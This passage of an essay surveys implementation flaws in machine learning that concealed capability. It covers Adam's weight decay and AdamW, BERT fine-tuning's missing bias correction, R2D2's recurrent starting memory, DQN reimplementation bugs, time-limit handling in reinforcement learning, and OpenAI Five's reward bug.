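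Most programmers no longer derive gradients by hand. *Reproducing word2vec with JAX*, a more recent version of CBOW, specifies only the averaging and the loss, and the JAX library computes the gradient, including the division by C. This removes one source of error, but neither automatic gradients nor gradient checks help if the program then misuses a correct gradient.

### Weight decay in the Adam optimizer

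An optimizer is the part of a training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, became one of the most popular. For every weight it keeps a running average m of recent gradients g, and a running average v of their squares:

m = 0.9 × previous m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × previous v + 0.001 × g²

It then changes the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. Dividing by √v makes the step size about the same for weights with small gradients as for weights with large ones.

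Programmers often combine an optimizer with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step and tends to help a network do well on new examples. They can shrink the weights directly or use L2 regularization, which adds a penalty of (λ/2) × weight² to the loss and therefore λ × weight to the gradient. In plain gradient descent, the two methods give the same result once λ is rescaled by the learning rate, so software libraries offered the penalty under the name "weight decay".

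With Adam they are different, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the two updates side by side, here slightly simplified:

with the penalty: new weight = old weight − learning rate × (m + λ × old weight) / √v

with true decay: new weight = old weight − learning rate × m/√v − learning rate × λ × old weight

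In the first error, Adam divides the weight decay by √v along with the rest of the gradient. Of two equally large weights, one whose gradients are typically 100 times larger therefore shrinks 100 times more slowly. The correction, known as AdamW, moves the decay term from the gradient to the final update.

Loshchilov and Hutter tested both versions on small photographs with a grid of learning rates and decay strengths. Adam's best results with the L2 penalty were about as good as its best results without it. At Adam's default learning rate, true decay cut the test error by 15% in relative terms, both on CIFAR-10 and on a shrunken version of ImageNet. The comparison is fairly clean because they tuned the decay strength separately for each version and found an advantage under three learning rate schedules. A group that classified brain signals told them that true decay raised accuracy from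 61.3% to 72.0% with one network and from 71.4% to 73.7% with another, with the other settings unchanged.

The flaw had supported a false or at least exaggerated belief that adaptive optimizers such as Adam generally do worse on new data. A 2017 paper by Ashia Wilson and colleagues had suggested this, and image researchers still got their best results from gradient descent with momentum. Some researchers looked for the cause in the adaptive methods themselves. Loshchilov and Hutter found that true weight decay, together with a schedule that repeatedly lowered and reset the learning rate, closed most of the gap between Adam and gradient descent with momentum on CIFAR-10 and roughly all of it on the small ImageNet pictures.

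Unlike the word2vec error, this was an inherited default. The code computed the penalty correctly, but people mistakenly assumed that an equivalence proved for one optimizer held for another. It is also not obvious that AdamW is the definitive "correct" version. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that researchers had widely adopted AdamW without a good understanding of why it works better, and suggests that it keeps different parts of a network learning at similar speeds. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) discusses further changes to the decay term, including one that makes the decay strength follow the learning rate as it falls. Still, the change has lasted, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a typical λ of 0.1 for training language models.

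### BERT and the missing bias correction

Adam's running averages, m and v, start at zero, so they are too small at first. After one step, m is 0.1 × g and v is 0.001 × g². The published algorithm corrects this by dividing m by 1 − 0.9^t and v by 1 − 0.999^t at step t. Without the correction, the update is too large because √v is further below its proper value than m is. The first step is 3.2 times the correct size, the tenth 6.5 times, the hundredth 3.2 times and the thousandth about 1.3 times.

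BERT is a language model that Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google released in 2018. They trained it on a large amount of text, and users adapted it to particular tasks by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled examples. The optimizer in Google's code, BERTAdam, already used true weight decay but left out the bias correction. The omission hardly matters over many thousands of steps, but people typically fine-tuned on small datasets for fewer than 1,000 steps. RTE, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, has about 2,500 training examples, and the usual three passes take some 230 steps. Even at the last step, the update is more than twice the intended size.

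Users knew that fine-tuning the larger BERT model was unreliable. Two runs that differed only in the random seed could produce a good model and a useless one. The common explanations were small datasets and "catastrophic forgetting", in which the model loses what it learned before. Researchers proposed several remedies, and many users ran the training repeatedly and kept the best result.

*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared the optimizer with and without the correction, using 50 random seeds on each of four small datasets. Without the correction, 48% of the runs on RTE scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. Restoring it greatly reduced the spread of results on all four datasets. As the formula predicts, the correction made no difference on a much larger dataset, where training lasted long enough for the error to fade.

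"Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning" then retested the published remedies for unstable training with the corrected optimizer. One of them, which pulls the weights back towards their pre-trained values, no longer gave a noticeable benefit. Another, which randomly resets weights to those values, helped less consistently than its inventors had reported. Training first on a large related task still worked well, but it needs a great deal of extra labelled data. Some of the research on stabilising BERT had probably been working around the effects of two missing lines of code. By then, the same lines were also missing from Hugging Face's Transformers, AllenNLP and several other libraries.

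In concurrent work, *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested the two common explanations for failed fine-tuning, forgetting and small datasets. In failed runs, the loss on the new task stayed at the level of guessing throughout. The model had learned nothing to replace its old knowledge, so the forgetting looked like a consequence of the failure. They also cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each. Failures became more common when they kept to three passes through the data, but when they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, only one of the 75 runs failed (25 per dataset). Small datasets had seemed to cause failures because people trained on them for so few steps.

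Their recommended recipe restores the correction and also trains for 20 passes instead of three. Over 25 seeds it gave these scores on RTE and on CoLA, a task about judging whether sentences are grammatical:

| Recipe | RTE average | RTE best run | CoLA average | CoLA best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.9 | 67.5 | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | 67.3 | 71.1 | 62.1 | 65.3 |

Average scores rose by more than 16 points, while the best scores rose by 3.6 points on RTE and 0.7 on CoLA. Someone who ran the old code 25 times and kept the best run would already have nearly matched BERT's best performance on these tasks, so the flaw hid the model's reliability much more than its peak ability.

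The bias correction accounts for only part of the gain, because the new recipe also trained for longer. Both groups found that longer training can largely make up for the missing correction, and Mosbach and colleagues got the best results from using both. An oversized early step did lasting damage partly because training usually stopped after three passes through the data, which left no time to recover.

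## R2D2: an agent trained with its memory set to zero, 2015 to 2019

No formula gives the right starting memory for a game-playing agent that trains on fragments of its old games, so researchers could not check this choice against one, as they could with the word2vec and BERT code. In 2015, two researchers compared the simplest choice, a memory of zero, with a more careful one. They found little difference and kept the simple one, and others followed them. R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN), which DeepMind researchers published in 2019, started from a different memory and more than quadrupled the best previous result on a standard set of 57 Atari games. It also differed from earlier agents in several other ways, and separating their effects takes some work.

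### Learning from replayed experience

R2D2 learns by Q-learning, which belongs to the family of methods that estimate the long-run reward of each possible action. If Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in situation s, and the action brings a reward r and leads to situation s′, the update is

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount and "max" selects the best action a′ in the new situation. Suppose the estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best estimate for the next situation is 6 and γ is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 6, or 6.94, so the estimate should rise.

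Atari games have too many situations to list in a table, so DeepMind's 2015 deep Q-network (DQN) used a neural network to compute the Q-values from the screen. This can be unstable because the network supplies part of its own target, so DQN computed the targets with an older copy of the network, which it updated only occasionally. It also stored its experience and trained on random samples of it, a technique called replay, which prevents a long run of nearly identical screens from dominating the training.

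DQN's input was the last four screens. A single screen of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and four screens are enough to show both. DQN had no access to anything that happened earlier, which a recurrent network can in principle keep in its memory.

During play, the memory starts at zero and the network updates it with each new screen. Replay is harder. If the program draws steps 500 to 580 of an old game, the network needs the memory from step 499, which depends on every screen up to that point. The program could run the network through all the earlier screens, which is slow, or set the memory to zero. It could also load the memory the agent had at the time, if it was saved, but the network's weights have changed since then, so it may not use the old numbers in the same way. As late as January 2019, *Self-organization of action hierarchy and compositionality by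 reinforcement learning* listed options like these and called the choice of starting state an open challenge.

### How zero became the default

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM and gave the network one screen at a time instead of four. They called the result DRQN and considered two ways of training it. "Sequential updates" started at the beginning of a stored game and carried the memory forward to the end. "Random updates" started at a random point with the memory set to zero and covered only a short stretch, ten steps in their experiments.

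They knew that with random updates, an LSTM has trouble learning to use anything that happened before a stretch began, because it starts each stretch with a blank memory. But they used random updates for all their published results, "to limit complexity", because the two methods reached similar scores on a set of games.

Hausknecht and Stone's comparison was unlikely to reveal much harm from starting the memory at zero. They could not identify a game among the 49 in the original DQN study that required more than the last four screens. So they created a need for memory by blanking each screen of Pong with 50% probability, but even then a player mostly has to bridge gaps of a few screens. Sequential updates also train on long runs of similar screens, which replay is supposed to prevent, and this could have cancelled out the benefit of a proper starting memory.

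On nine ordinary games, DRQN did about as well as DQN overall. It scored 2,875 to DQN's 519 on Frostbite, but 3,269 to DQN's 6,923 on Beam Rider. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that, given the same length of history, recurrence "confers no systematic advantage when learning to play the game". Their conclusion fairly summarized the results, but it gave other researchers little reason to revisit the starting memory.

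*On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2017) cited the comparison as a reason to adopt random updates, which performed about as well and took much less computation to train. *Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) did the same. It also mentioned another group's observation that Q-values for the first observations in a replayed sequence can be inaccurate. That group trained only on the last observations, an approach that was later part of R2D2's remedy.

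The best-known agent of this kind before R2D2 was Reactor, which Gruslys, Dabney and colleagues introduced in *The Reactor* (2017). It trained an LSTM on replayed sequences of 33 steps. They chose an LSTM over a stack of recent screens because it was simpler to program and needed less computing, as each screen went through the image-processing layers only once, rather than to give the agent a long memory. According to the R2D2 paper, Reactor also used the zero start state. It received one screen at a time, so at the first step of each replayed sequence it could not tell which way anything was moving, but training still penalised it for a wrong estimate at that step.

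### Stored state and burn-in

Most of R2D2's design came from Ape-X, a DeepMind agent without a recurrent network. In *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), Horgan, Quan and colleagues ran 360 copies of the agent at once, each playing its own game and sending its experience to a shared replay memory. A single learner trained on samples from that memory and regularly sent new weights to the copies. Together the copies produced about 50,000 frames a second, equal to almost 14 minutes of play at the console's normal 60 frames a second.

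Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), added an LSTM to this design and asked how to choose its starting memory. They thought starting from zero could cause two problems. First, the memory is zero only at the beginning of a game in real play, but in replay it could be zero at any moment, so the network has to learn to make sensible estimates from a memory it would otherwise rarely have. Second, the network may learn not to rely on its memory, because it regularly loses it in training.

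Their remedies were "stored state", which saves the agent's memory along with its experience, and "burn-in", which lets the network warm up before training begins. R2D2 combines them as follows:

1. While playing, the agent records its screens, actions and rewards, together with the contents of its LSTM memory.
2. The learner draws 64 sequences from the replay memory, each with 40 burn-in steps followed by 80 training steps.
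3. It sets the LSTM's memory to the saved value from the start of the sequence instead of to zero.
4. It runs the current network over the 40 burn-in steps. This updates the memory, but the learner computes no loss and does not change the weights.
5. It continues through the next 80 steps, compares each Q-value with its target and adjusts the weights.

Each remedy makes up for a weakness in the other. The saved memory can contain information from hundreds of steps earlier, but it is "stale" because an older version of the network produced it. Burn-in gives the current network 40 steps to update the memory. With burn-in alone, the memory is never stale, but it contains nothing from before those 40 steps.

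To measure the damage, Kapturowski and colleagues compared the Q-values that the current network computes from two memories: h, which the agent had when it played that step, and ĥ, which training reconstructs for the same step. If q(h) is the list of Q-values for all the possible actions, the Q-value discrepancy is

ΔQ = ‖q(ĥ) − q(h)‖ / |largest Q-value in the sequence|

The double bars mean the list's length as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose there are two actions, with Q-values of 10 and 8 from the original memory and 7 and 4 from the reconstructed one. The differences are 3 and 4, so the length is 5. If the largest Q-value in the sequence is 10, ΔQ is 0.5. Dividing by the largest Q-value makes games with very different scores comparable.

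"Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning" measured the discrepancy ΔQ at the first and last training steps of replayed sequences from DMLab, a collection of tasks in a three-dimensional world seen in first person. Memory matters more there than in most Atari games, because the agent often has to remember what is behind it or around a corner. The zero start state gave by far the largest discrepancies. These discrepancies shrank towards the end of the sequence, as the network recovered from its blank start, but remained larger than with stored state. Burn-in alone helped mainly at the beginning. Combining burn-in with stored state gave the smallest discrepancies at the last step.

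The measure is biased in favour of stored state. It uses the original memory h as the standard of comparison, although h is itself stale. With stored state and no burn-in, ĥ and h are the same at the first step, so the discrepancy there is zero by construction. The learning curves, which show the agent's score during training, are better evidence. On the DMLab levels tested, burn-in alone raised scores noticeably, stored state raised them more consistently, and the combination was the most reliable.

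The benefit of burn-in is surprising, because it only exempts the first 40 steps from training. Kapturowski and colleagues checked informally whether the benefit came from the longer sequences. They trained from a zero start on all the steps, including the ones burn-in would skip, and this did worse. They suggested that the first few estimates after a zero start are so inaccurate that training on them damages the network, because the weights change to reduce errors that would hardly ever occur in play, possibly at the expense of estimates that matter.

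### Testing whether the agents used their memory

An agent can score higher without remembering more. To test for memory, Kapturowski and colleagues took two trained agents, one trained with stored state and one with the zero start state, and let them use only their most recent k steps of history. If an agent depends on long memory, its score should fall as k shrinks.

They ran this test on Ms. Pac-Man and on a DMLab water maze. In the maze, the agent has to find a hidden platform. The program then moves the agent somewhere else, and it has to find the platform again. An agent that remembers the platform's location can go straight back instead of searching again.

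With full memory, the stored-state agent did better than the zero-start agent in the water maze and about equally well on Ms. Pac-Man. In both games, its score fell much faster as its history got shorter. It had apparently learned to rely on its memory in both, but this helped only where the task required remembering. The zero-start agent's score may have held steadier partly because that agent had more practice with short histories. That practice would not explain its lower score in the maze with full memory, which is the more important result.

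The Ms. Pac-Man result also helps explain why nobody found the problem earlier. The zero start state changed what the agent learned but left its score about the same, and the score is what researchers normally look at. Someone who repeated the 2015 comparison on Ms. Pac-Man alone could have reached the same conclusion as Hausknecht and Stone.

### The scores

Researchers usually report Atari results as human-normalized scores:

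100% × (agent's score − random play) / (human's score − random play)

In the brick-breaking game Breakout, for example, random play scores 1.7 points, the human reference player 30.5 and DQN 385.5, by Gruslys and colleagues' figures. DQN's normalized score is therefore 383.8/28.8, or about 1,333%. The usual summary is the median over all 57 games, known as Atari-57:

| Agent | Memory | Median score on Atari-57 |
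|---|---|---|
| Reactor | LSTM, zero start state | 187% |
| Ape-X | Recent screens only | 434.1% |
| R2D2 without recurrence | Recent screens only | 589.2% |
| R2D2 | LSTM, stored state and burn-in | 1920.6% |

R2D2 beat the human reference player in 52 of the 57 games, more than any earlier agent. It used the same network design and settings for every game.

The jump in the median does not mean that R2D2 played four times as well as Ape-X overall. The median of 57 scores is the 29th in order. Gruslys and colleagues had already pointed out that very easy and very hard games have practically no effect on it, so an agent that scores nothing in the notoriously difficult Montezuma's Revenge can have the same median as one that scores 2,500. A moderate improvement in skill can also add hundreds of percentage points to the score in a game like Breakout, where a good agent can score many times the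 human total.

Reactor's low score cannot show how much the zero start state lowered performance, because Reactor also differed from R2D2 in its amount of training and its learning algorithm. Both agents trained an LSTM from replay, and R2D2's median score was ten times Reactor's. Kapturowski and colleagues suggested that the starting state might explain the large difference. But Reactor's 187% came from 200 million frames per game, and R2D2 used roughly 100 times as many, according to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). Reactor improved to 230% when Gruslys and colleagues trained it on 500 million frames. Its learning algorithm also trains a separate policy for choosing actions alongside the Q-values, which R2D2's does not.

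Ape-X is a fairer comparison, since it trained on 22.8 billion frames per game, about as many as R2D2. That is around 12 years of continuous play.

On DMLab-30, a set of 30 levels, R2D2's main rival was IMPALA, another DeepMind agent with many players and a recurrent network. IMPALA's published median score was 49.0%. Kapturowski and colleagues reran it with a better set of actions and more training, and it reached 107.5%. R2D2 only matched the rerun. If they had used the published figure, R2D2 would have appeared to double the previous best result, and readers would probably have credited its new way of handling memory.

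IMPALA's improvement may therefore be another case of hidden capability. A limited list of actions can hold an agent back however well it learns, for instance by preventing precise turns, and correcting the list requires no new learning method. But the rerun also trained for longer, so it is unclear how much of the increase of 58.5 percentage points came from the new actions.

### What else R2D2 changed

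Besides adding the LSTM and its starting memory, Kapturowski and colleagues changed several parts of Ape-X. They raised the discount γ from 0.99 to 0.997. Rewards count for noticeably less after about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so this extended the agent's horizon from about 100 steps to about 333. Atari agents usually choose an action once every four frames, so the horizon grew from about 7 seconds of play to about 22.

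They also changed the treatment of rewards. DQN and many of its successors clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which made large scores easier to handle but left the agent unable to distinguish a 10-point prize from a 1,000-point one. R2D2 instead used unclipped rewards and compressed the Q-values with a function close to

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1)

This turns 100 into about 9 and 10,000 into about 99, so large rewards still count for more without overwhelming training. An agent trained on the true values of its rewards can pursue the ones that add most to the final score.

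The third change was to prioritization, the practice of replaying some experiences more often than others. Ape-X draws an experience with a probability proportional to

(size of its error)^0.6

so that the learner concentrates on situations where its estimates are poor. R2D2 raised the exponent to 0.9. Under the old rule, an experience with ten times the error came up about 4 times as often, and under the new rule about 8 times as often. Because R2D2 replays whole sequences, it also needed a single error for each one. It used a mixture of the largest error and the average, weighted heavily towards the largest, so that one surprising moment would not disappear in 80 ordinary ones. R2D2 also stopped treating the loss of a life as the end of a game, a common shortcut in earlier Atari agents.

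The version without recurrence, which had an ordinary layer in place of the LSTM but included the other changes, had a median of 589.2%, about 1.4 times Ape-X's. Adding recurrence multiplied the median by another 3.3. In ablations on individual games, removing the LSTM also lowered scores most consistently, while restoring the old discount or the clipped rewards helped in some games and hurt in others.

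The factor of 3.3 comes from comparing an agent with an LSTM to one without, so it does not isolate the effect of correcting the starting memory. The summary of Atari-57 results has no entry for R2D2 with an LSTM and a zero start state, and that agent's median could have been anywhere from about 589% to about 1921%. The direct comparisons of starting states are mainly on DMLab levels, and the Atari game in the memory test, Ms. Pac-Man, showed little difference in score.

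The LSTM may have helped on Atari for reasons other than better memory. Kapturowski and colleagues were surprised that it raised scores even in games such as Breakout, where the recent screens contain almost everything a player needs to know. They suggested that training a recurrent network might also help the agent learn a better internal description of the screen. If so, part of the gain did not come from remembering the past, and an agent with a zero start state could have had some of it too.

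### What later work found

The strongest evidence against the popular version of the story came from DeepMind within a year. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) introduced R2D3, which combines R2D2 with recordings of human players. Kapturowski was a co-author. R2D3 set the memory to zero at the start of each 80-step sequence, used the first 40 steps for burn-in and trained on the other 40. The team also tried storing the old memories, but "did not find this to improve performance over zero initialization with burn-in".

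Gulcehre and colleagues tested R2D3 on eight tasks in a three-dimensional world, several of which require memory. In one, the agent sees a coloured sensor, walks down a long hallway to a room full of blocks and has to bring back one of the same colour. So stored state may have failed to help for some reason other than the tasks being too easy. But they gave no scores for the comparison, and the reward was so hard to find that how the agent explored may have mattered more than its starting memory. They also wrote that R2D3 without the human recordings "corresponds exactly" to R2D2, even though it lacked the stored state, so they evidently did not consider stored state essential to R2D2.

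R2D3's result does not show that the original zero start state was sound, because burn-in had removed part of the problem. R2D3 also started from zero, but its memory reflected 40 steps of play by the time training began, whereas agents such as DRQN began training at once. Kapturowski and colleagues had also found that burn-in helped by itself, although stored state helped more in their experiments. Training on the first few steps after a blank start was apparently harmful, and there is more than one way to avoid it.

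Other programmers kept both remedies. *Acme* (2020), which describes a DeepMind software library for reinforcement learning, presents stored state as the fix for the missing starting memory and burn-in as the fix for the staleness that stored state introduces. But the best settings depend on the rest of the system. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) adapted the method to a single player instead of hundreds. With fewer players, new experience arrives more slowly, and saved memories can become more outdated before the learner uses them. The adapted version performed well with much shorter training sequences and a much longer burn-in than R2D2's.

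The same issue arises in PPO, a popular algorithm that trains on each batch of new experience several times and then discards it. The first update changes the weights, so memories saved with the batch are slightly stale by the second update. *Stale hidden states in PPO-LSTM* drew on R2D2's findings to examine this. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes an agent that can recompute its saved memories before each pass through the batch. This is practical when the batch is small and recent, but it would take a great deal of computation for a replay memory containing millions of steps.

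Recurrence has not helped every agent. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, tested it on Rainbow, a DeepMind agent from 2017, and on a much stronger successor, Beyond the Rainbow. On five representative Atari games, the stronger agent benefited from recurrence, but Rainbow gained nothing from either a conventional LSTM or their own less compute-intensive design, RISE. On the full Atari benchmark, RISE raised the stronger agent's average score, excluding the highest and lowest quarters, by 35.6%. Clark and colleagues suspect that Rainbow plays too poorly to benefit from memory. If so, R2D2's factor of 3.3 depended partly on the strength of the Ape-X design and on the other changes, and someone who added the same LSTM to an older agent might have seen no improvement.

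RISE reduces the computation needed for replay by separating the recurrent network from most of the image processing. A fixed network, already trained on ordinary photographs, turns each screen into 512 numbers, which the program stores with the agent's experience. The LSTM can then run over the last 160 steps using its current weights, without reprocessing all those screens. R2D2 needs 15,360 passes through its image-processing layers for each batch, compared with 512 for RISE, although an R2D2 batch also trains 20 times as many Q-values.

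Clark and colleagues also tried storing image descriptions from the agent's own network. These became outdated as the network changed, but scores fell only slightly. This suggests that some outdated data is tolerable, but it does not show that outdated memories are harmless, because in RISE only the inputs to the LSTM were outdated and the current network still rebuilt the memory from them. An LSTM that loads an old memory starts from a state produced by its earlier weights, and any error in that state can carry forward from step to step.

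### Was it a one-line fix?

People discussing AI progress sometimes cite R2D2 as a powerful method that a bug had crippled until someone made a tiny correction. The correction was indeed small. Burn-in only requires the program to ignore the loss on the first part of each sequence. Stored state requires the players to save the memory, the replay system to keep it and the learner to load it, but this is still very little code compared with the rest of a distributed agent. However, *Deep Q-network using reservoir computing with multi-layered readout* (2022) describes R2D2's procedures for sampling experience as very complex and computationally demanding. Burn-in alone makes the network process 120 steps to train on 80.

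The zero start state is more accurately called an inherited default than a bug. It did what its programmers intended, and Hausknecht and Stone had tested it and stated its main drawback. Others then used it in larger agents and for longer tasks without repeating the test. The default lasted about three years and supported the mistaken belief that the starting memory makes little difference. That belief was roughly true for the games on which people had checked it.

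On DMLab, there is good evidence that the method had a hidden capability. Only the treatment of the starting memory changed, scores improved on several levels, and the water maze result fits the explanation that the agent had learned to remember for longer. The size of the effect is less certain, because the R2D3 paper reported no benefit from stored state once burn-in was in use.

In the popular account, the correction gets far more credit for R2D2's Atari results than anyone has shown it deserves. The median score rose from Ape-X's 434.1% to R2D2's 1920.6%, a factor of 4.4. Changes unrelated to recurrence supplied a factor of 1.4. The rest came from adding an LSTM together with both remedies, and no published median separates the LSTM from the remedies. A programmer who had thought of stored state in 2015 would still have needed the hundreds of parallel players and billions of frames that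 Ape-X made practical in 2018 to match R2D2's score. "One-line fix" is a reasonable description of burn-in and its effect on some tasks that require memory, but not of the rise in the Atari median.

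## Other reinforcement learning cases, 2017 to 2024

Careful people had tested the zero start state and kept it. Many other reinforcement learning programs have contained flaws that were easier to recognise once someone looked, such as a misread instruction, a badly converted screen image, and a penalty for good performance.

### OpenAI's reproduction of DQN

In May 2017, OpenAI (2017) released its own version of DQN, DeepMind's Atari agent, as the first part of a collection called Baselines. It wanted researchers to have reliable versions of older methods, so that new methods would not seem better only because they were compared with buggy or badly tuned versions of old ones. It also looked at ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms, and six had subtle bugs that users had found and the programmers had confirmed.

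Ten programs is a small sample, and the count includes only bugs that someone had already found. Not all of the bugs hid an ability. Some mild ones made the program ignore the gradient on some examples, but the serious ones inflated the reported scores.

One mistake came from an ambiguous sentence in the DQN paper, which advised clipping the error, δ, to between −1 and 1. The error is the gap between the Q-learning target and the network's estimate. With a loss of δ²/2, the gradient with respect to the estimate has size δ, so a programmer could clip either δ inside the loss or the gradient itself. If δ is 5, clipping the gradient still moves the estimate towards the target, as though the error were 1. Clipping δ inside the loss makes the gradient zero, as in Karpathy's example of a capped loss, so the estimate doesn't move. OpenAI thought this was the more natural reading, and one DQN implementation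 had followed it and performed worse as a result.

Suppose an agent expects five more points and then loses the game. The target is 0 and the error is −5. The faulty program ignores this error, although the agent could learn more from it than from almost any other in the game. The agent still learns from small errors, and many errors are small because DQN also clips its rewards, so it can play passably.

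OpenAI's programmers made a different mistake in their own code. Like most DQN programs, theirs converted the screen to shades of grey to save computation. The agent did badly at Seaquest, a submarine game, and when the programmers looked at the converted images, they saw no enemy fish. The learning algorithm was sound, but they had set the weight for green incorrectly, which made the fish vanish into the background. Adjusting the colour values made the fish visible again, though OpenAI gave no scores from before and after the change.

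### Why the scores give little warning

A low score in Seaquest could be due to a bug, bad luck or the limits of the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found many sources of randomness in reinforcement learning experiments and showed that small procedural details can be critical.

Suppose the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 30% of their average. The difference between two averages of n runs then has a standard error of 30% × √(2/n), which is 19% for five runs and about 5% for 80. A bug that lowers an agent's score by 15% would be hard to see with five runs of each version and fairly clear with 80, but few people have the resources for 80.

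Watching the agent play is not much help in finding bugs. OpenAI showed an agent pressing random buttons in the game H.E.R.O. and warned that it would be easy to mistake this for the early stages of learning. Tuning can also hide a bug. The programmers found that performance depended heavily on how quickly the agent reduced its random actions. In their final version, the proportion of random actions fell to 10% over the first million steps and to 1% over the next 24 million. If they had tuned this schedule before fixing the code, they would probably have chosen values that made up for the bugs, as Rahtz may have done with his dropout error.

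According to OpenAI, its programmers found most of these bugs by reading the code repeatedly and asking what could go wrong with each line. It added that even experienced researchers underestimate how many readings this takes.

### Games stopped by the clock

Training programs usually stop a game after a fixed number of steps and begin another, so that the agent meets a variety of situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, described a common mistake in how programs handle these interruptions. Let V(s) be the agent's estimate of all the future reward it can expect from situation s. The correct target for V(s) is

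r, if the game really ended

r + γ × V(s′), otherwise, including when the clock ran out

The faulty version uses r alone in both cases, as if no reward could ever have followed.

Take a simulated robot that earns one point for every step it keeps hopping and could go on for ever. With γ at 0.99, its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 points. When the clock stops the game, the faulty program sets a target of 1 instead of 100. The robot cannot see the clock, so the same posture has a target of about 100 on most occasions and 1 on others, and the network settles on a compromise. If one update in T is wrong, the estimate ends up near

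V = 1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − 1/T))

This is 91 for a limit of 1,000 steps, 67 for 200 steps and 34 for 50 steps, so a long time limit hides most of the error.

The error lowers some estimates by a larger proportion than others, so the agent can choose the wrong actions. Pardo and colleagues used a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, where each move subtracted a point and every game ended after three steps. The faulty agent always went for the nearest goal, while the corrected one learned to go for the more valuable goal, which is the best policy when the time limit is only there to make training convenient.

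They then corrected PPO by removing software that disguised timeouts as real endings and by letting the program use the estimated value of the last situation. A one-legged robot called Hopper, trained on games of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. In tests with ten random seeds, the corrected version clearly beat ordinary PPO on Hopper and on a two-legged walker. The margin was even wider on a task of pushing a cube to one target after another, where training games lasted 50 steps and test games 1,000.

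The flaw had also supported a doubtful belief, reported by another group, that a large replay memory can seriously harm learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result on one of that group's tasks, a grid with a limit of 200 steps. Once they handled the timeouts correctly, the agent learned much faster and the size of the memory made almost no difference. The situations in which an agent runs out of time change as its behaviour changes, and a large memory keeps the old, misleading endings for longer.

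A related experiment suggests why people had not noticed the problem. In this experiment the time limit was a real part of the task, and the remedy was to tell the agent how much time remained. On some tasks, an agent without this information kept pace at first and then levelled off. Agents that walk badly fall over long before the time limit, so the harm appeared only after the agent had learned to walk well enough to reach the limit constantly. Its learning curve therefore looked like that of a method that had reached the best it could do. In many Atari experiments the limit is five minutes of play, which agents rarely reach.

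The confusion has lasted, even though software for building tasks now often reports the two kinds of ending with separate signals. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) for MOMAland, a library of tasks for groups of agents, record a correction in November 2026 to three tasks that had returned the signals in the wrong order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between the two kinds of ending the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

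### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a far more expensive project, had a flaw in the reward itself. It trained five neural networks to play as a team in Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes fight for control of a map. A match lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 moves from each hero. The networks learned with a version of PPO, playing the equivalent of 180 years of games against themselves every day.

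OpenAI (2018) reported that by June 2018 the system had decisively beaten a team of employees from the company that makes the game. It had also won two of its first three games against an amateur team at the 93rd percentile of players, and two of three against a semi-professional team at the 99th. All this time, the code had been giving its heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, even though heroes gain levels by playing well.

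OpenAI plotted the training curve of this code against that of a version with "a number of bugs" fixed, and concluded that it is "possible to beat good humans while still hiding serious bugs". The fixed version also corrected other faults, including rare crashes during training, so the comparison cannot show how much the level 25 penalty mattered. OpenAI did not give a figure for the improvement in its text.

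The penalty probably did limited damage because a hero could earn a lot of reward before reaching level 25. The reward counted wealth, kills, deaths and other measures that people use to follow a game, and most of these still encouraged good play. The program also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's. If heroes on both sides reached level 25, their penalties would have partly cancelled out.

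The agents also made up for missing information. For some time, their input left out the areas where an enemy's shrapnel was falling, which human players can see on the screen. The heroes learned to walk out of the shrapnel when their health began to drop, although they could not avoid walking into it. This looked sensible, so a programmer watching might never have suspected that part of the input was missing.

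jsevillamol, in *jsevillamol's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, treated the level 25 bug as weak evidence against the idea that small errors in an agent's goals always grow into large ones. The same tolerance makes errors hard to find. If the penalty had ruined the agents' play, someone would have looked for it at once.

OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018. Afterward, OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* listed bug fixes and more training among the next steps. When the system won in April 2019, OpenAI attributed the change to eight times as much training computation, so the later success should not be credited to bug fixes. OpenAI had expected games this long to require a fundamentally new method, but found that an existing one, PPO, was adequate at sufficient scale. PPO's ability to plan over long periods was a hidden capability only in a loose sense, because it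 emerged only with far more computation than the earlier results had used.

### What made PPO better than its predecessor

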